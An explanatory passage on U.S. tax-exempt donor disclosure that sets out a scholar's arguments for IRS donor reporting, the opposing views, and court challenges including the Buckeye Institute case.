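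Walter also said in his written statement that Hackney had called for abolishing private foundations. That overstates Hackney's position in 2020, when he leaned toward denying them tax exemption. Hackney's written testimony proposed neither step.

### Donor names

Hackney thought that an agency with few auditors needed more information from the groups it oversees, but the IRS had recently stopped collecting some of it. Exempt organizations had reported their large donors to the agency since the first Form 990, for the 1941 tax year. The modern form covers anyone who gave at least $5,000 or 2 percent of the year's donations, whichever is greater. The IRS generally has to keep these names from the public. In 2020 the Treasury and the IRS ended the reporting requirement for most organizations other than charities, including social welfare organizations and trade associations.

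"Dark money" organizations are tax-exempt groups that engage in political advocacy without publicly naming their donors. After 2020 they no longer had to name them to the IRS either. In *Dark Money Darker?*, Hackney (2021) argued that this change was a mistake and that the IRS, the Treasury and Congress should reconsider it.

One of his reasons was that donors can control an organization without holding a formal position in it. Suppose someone gives $2 million to a social welfare organization, which then hires the donor's company at an inflated price. Federal law taxes insiders who take more from such an organization than they are due, and a substantial contributor can count as an insider. Form 990 names officers and directors, but unless the organization also reports its large donors, the IRS has no reliable way to learn who they are.

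Donor names can also help the IRS detect groups that work together to get around the limits on campaigning. In Hackney's Senate testimony, he gave the example of a donor who gives $1 million to a social welfare organization, which spends 49 percent on campaigns and passes 50 percent to a second group. The second group does the same. By the third group, total campaign spending has reached $857,500, and in a longer chain it would approach $980,000. Each group could claim that it spent less than half its money on politics. Hackney doubted that the arrangement would be legal, but thought it would be much harder to detect without donor names. Groups must still report the grants they make, so the IRS could trace the money from the groups that gave it, though he expected that to be slower and less reliable.

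Donor names can help other agencies too. Foreigners may not contribute to American campaigns, and the FEC has an interest in knowing whether they are doing so through a nonprofit. When the IRS ended the requirement, it said that campaign finance and state nonprofit law were not part of its mission. Hackney replied that Congress had designed tax law to work alongside both. He also argued that the public has an interest in seeing these laws enforced equally.

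He also claimed that reporting donors deters tax avoidance, which is harder to support. He pointed to Treasury findings that people comply least when no third party reports their income. Reporting works well for wages partly because the IRS can compare an employer's report with the worker's tax return. A gift to a social welfare organization usually isn't deductible, so the IRS often has nothing on the donor's return to compare.

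Bradley Smith, a former FEC chairman, opposed this kind of disclosure at the Senate hearing. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Senate Hearing Highlights Threats of IRS Abuse* reports that he told senators the IRS had a history of using such information to target political opponents. The Roundtable, a membership group for donors, added that disclosure would discourage people from speaking and joining groups. Keeping the names from the public reduces that risk but does not help donors who fear the IRS itself. Hackney's criticism of the agency's carelessness in the Tea Party cases gives them some reason for concern.

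### The court fight over charities' donors

The 2020 change left the requirement in place for charities because Congress had written it into the tax code in 1969. The requirement for other groups rested on a regulation that the Treasury could withdraw. Opponents of the charity requirement have therefore had to challenge it in court.

They had already defeated a similar state rule in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), when the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities raising money there give the state their federal donor lists. The Court said its opinion did not cover campaign finance or tax law, so the federal requirement remained in force. Hackney and eleven other scholars had filed a brief supporting California. In February 2022, a Pennsylvania House committee asked Hackney to explain what the decision meant for donor disclosure and campaign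 finance.

The Buckeye Institute, a libertarian-leaning Ohio think tank, sued the IRS in 2022, arguing that the federal requirement violated the First Amendment. In November 2023 the trial judge refused to rule for either side without a trial, according to the think tank's timeline. The judge had decided that the requirement must pass exacting scrutiny, under which the government has to show that disclosure is closely tied to an important interest. The Institute for Free Speech, which Smith founded, joined the think tank in filing an amended complaint the next month.

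A divided Sixth Circuit upheld the donor reporting requirement on November 25, 2026 (Beihl, 2026, *In Free Speech v. Dark Money Disclosure Case About Large Nonprofit Donors*). According to *The Buckeye Institute and Donor Disclosure* (Brunson, 2026), a post on the Nonprofit Law Prof Blog, the majority saw the requirement as a minor condition of a tax benefit, closely related to policing tax exemption. It also objected that Buckeye wanted both tax exemption and deductible gifts without reporting its donors. The dissent complained that the majority had applied rational basis review, a much easier test for the government to pass. The appeals court told the trial judge to rule for the IRS.

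The majority added that Buckeye could exercise its First Amendment rights through an affiliate, much as the Supreme Court had told charities in *Regan* that they could lobby through a social welfare organization. Brunson, a law professor, thought the result was probably correct but doubted that the option of using an affiliate could justify restricting constitutional rights.

The decision does not restore the requirement Hackney wrote about in 2021. The Treasury could bring it back with a new regulation, but the majority's reasoning would only partly support that regulation. Donors to social welfare organizations and trade associations get no charitable deduction, so the complaint about claiming both benefits would not apply. The argument about affiliates would also be weaker, because a social welfare affiliate would have to report its large donors too.

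The charity requirement still faces opposition. In July 2026 the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's legal center filed its own suit to stop the IRS from collecting donor information from nonprofits, according to *Taxpayer group sues IRS over donor lists* (Cohn, 2026).
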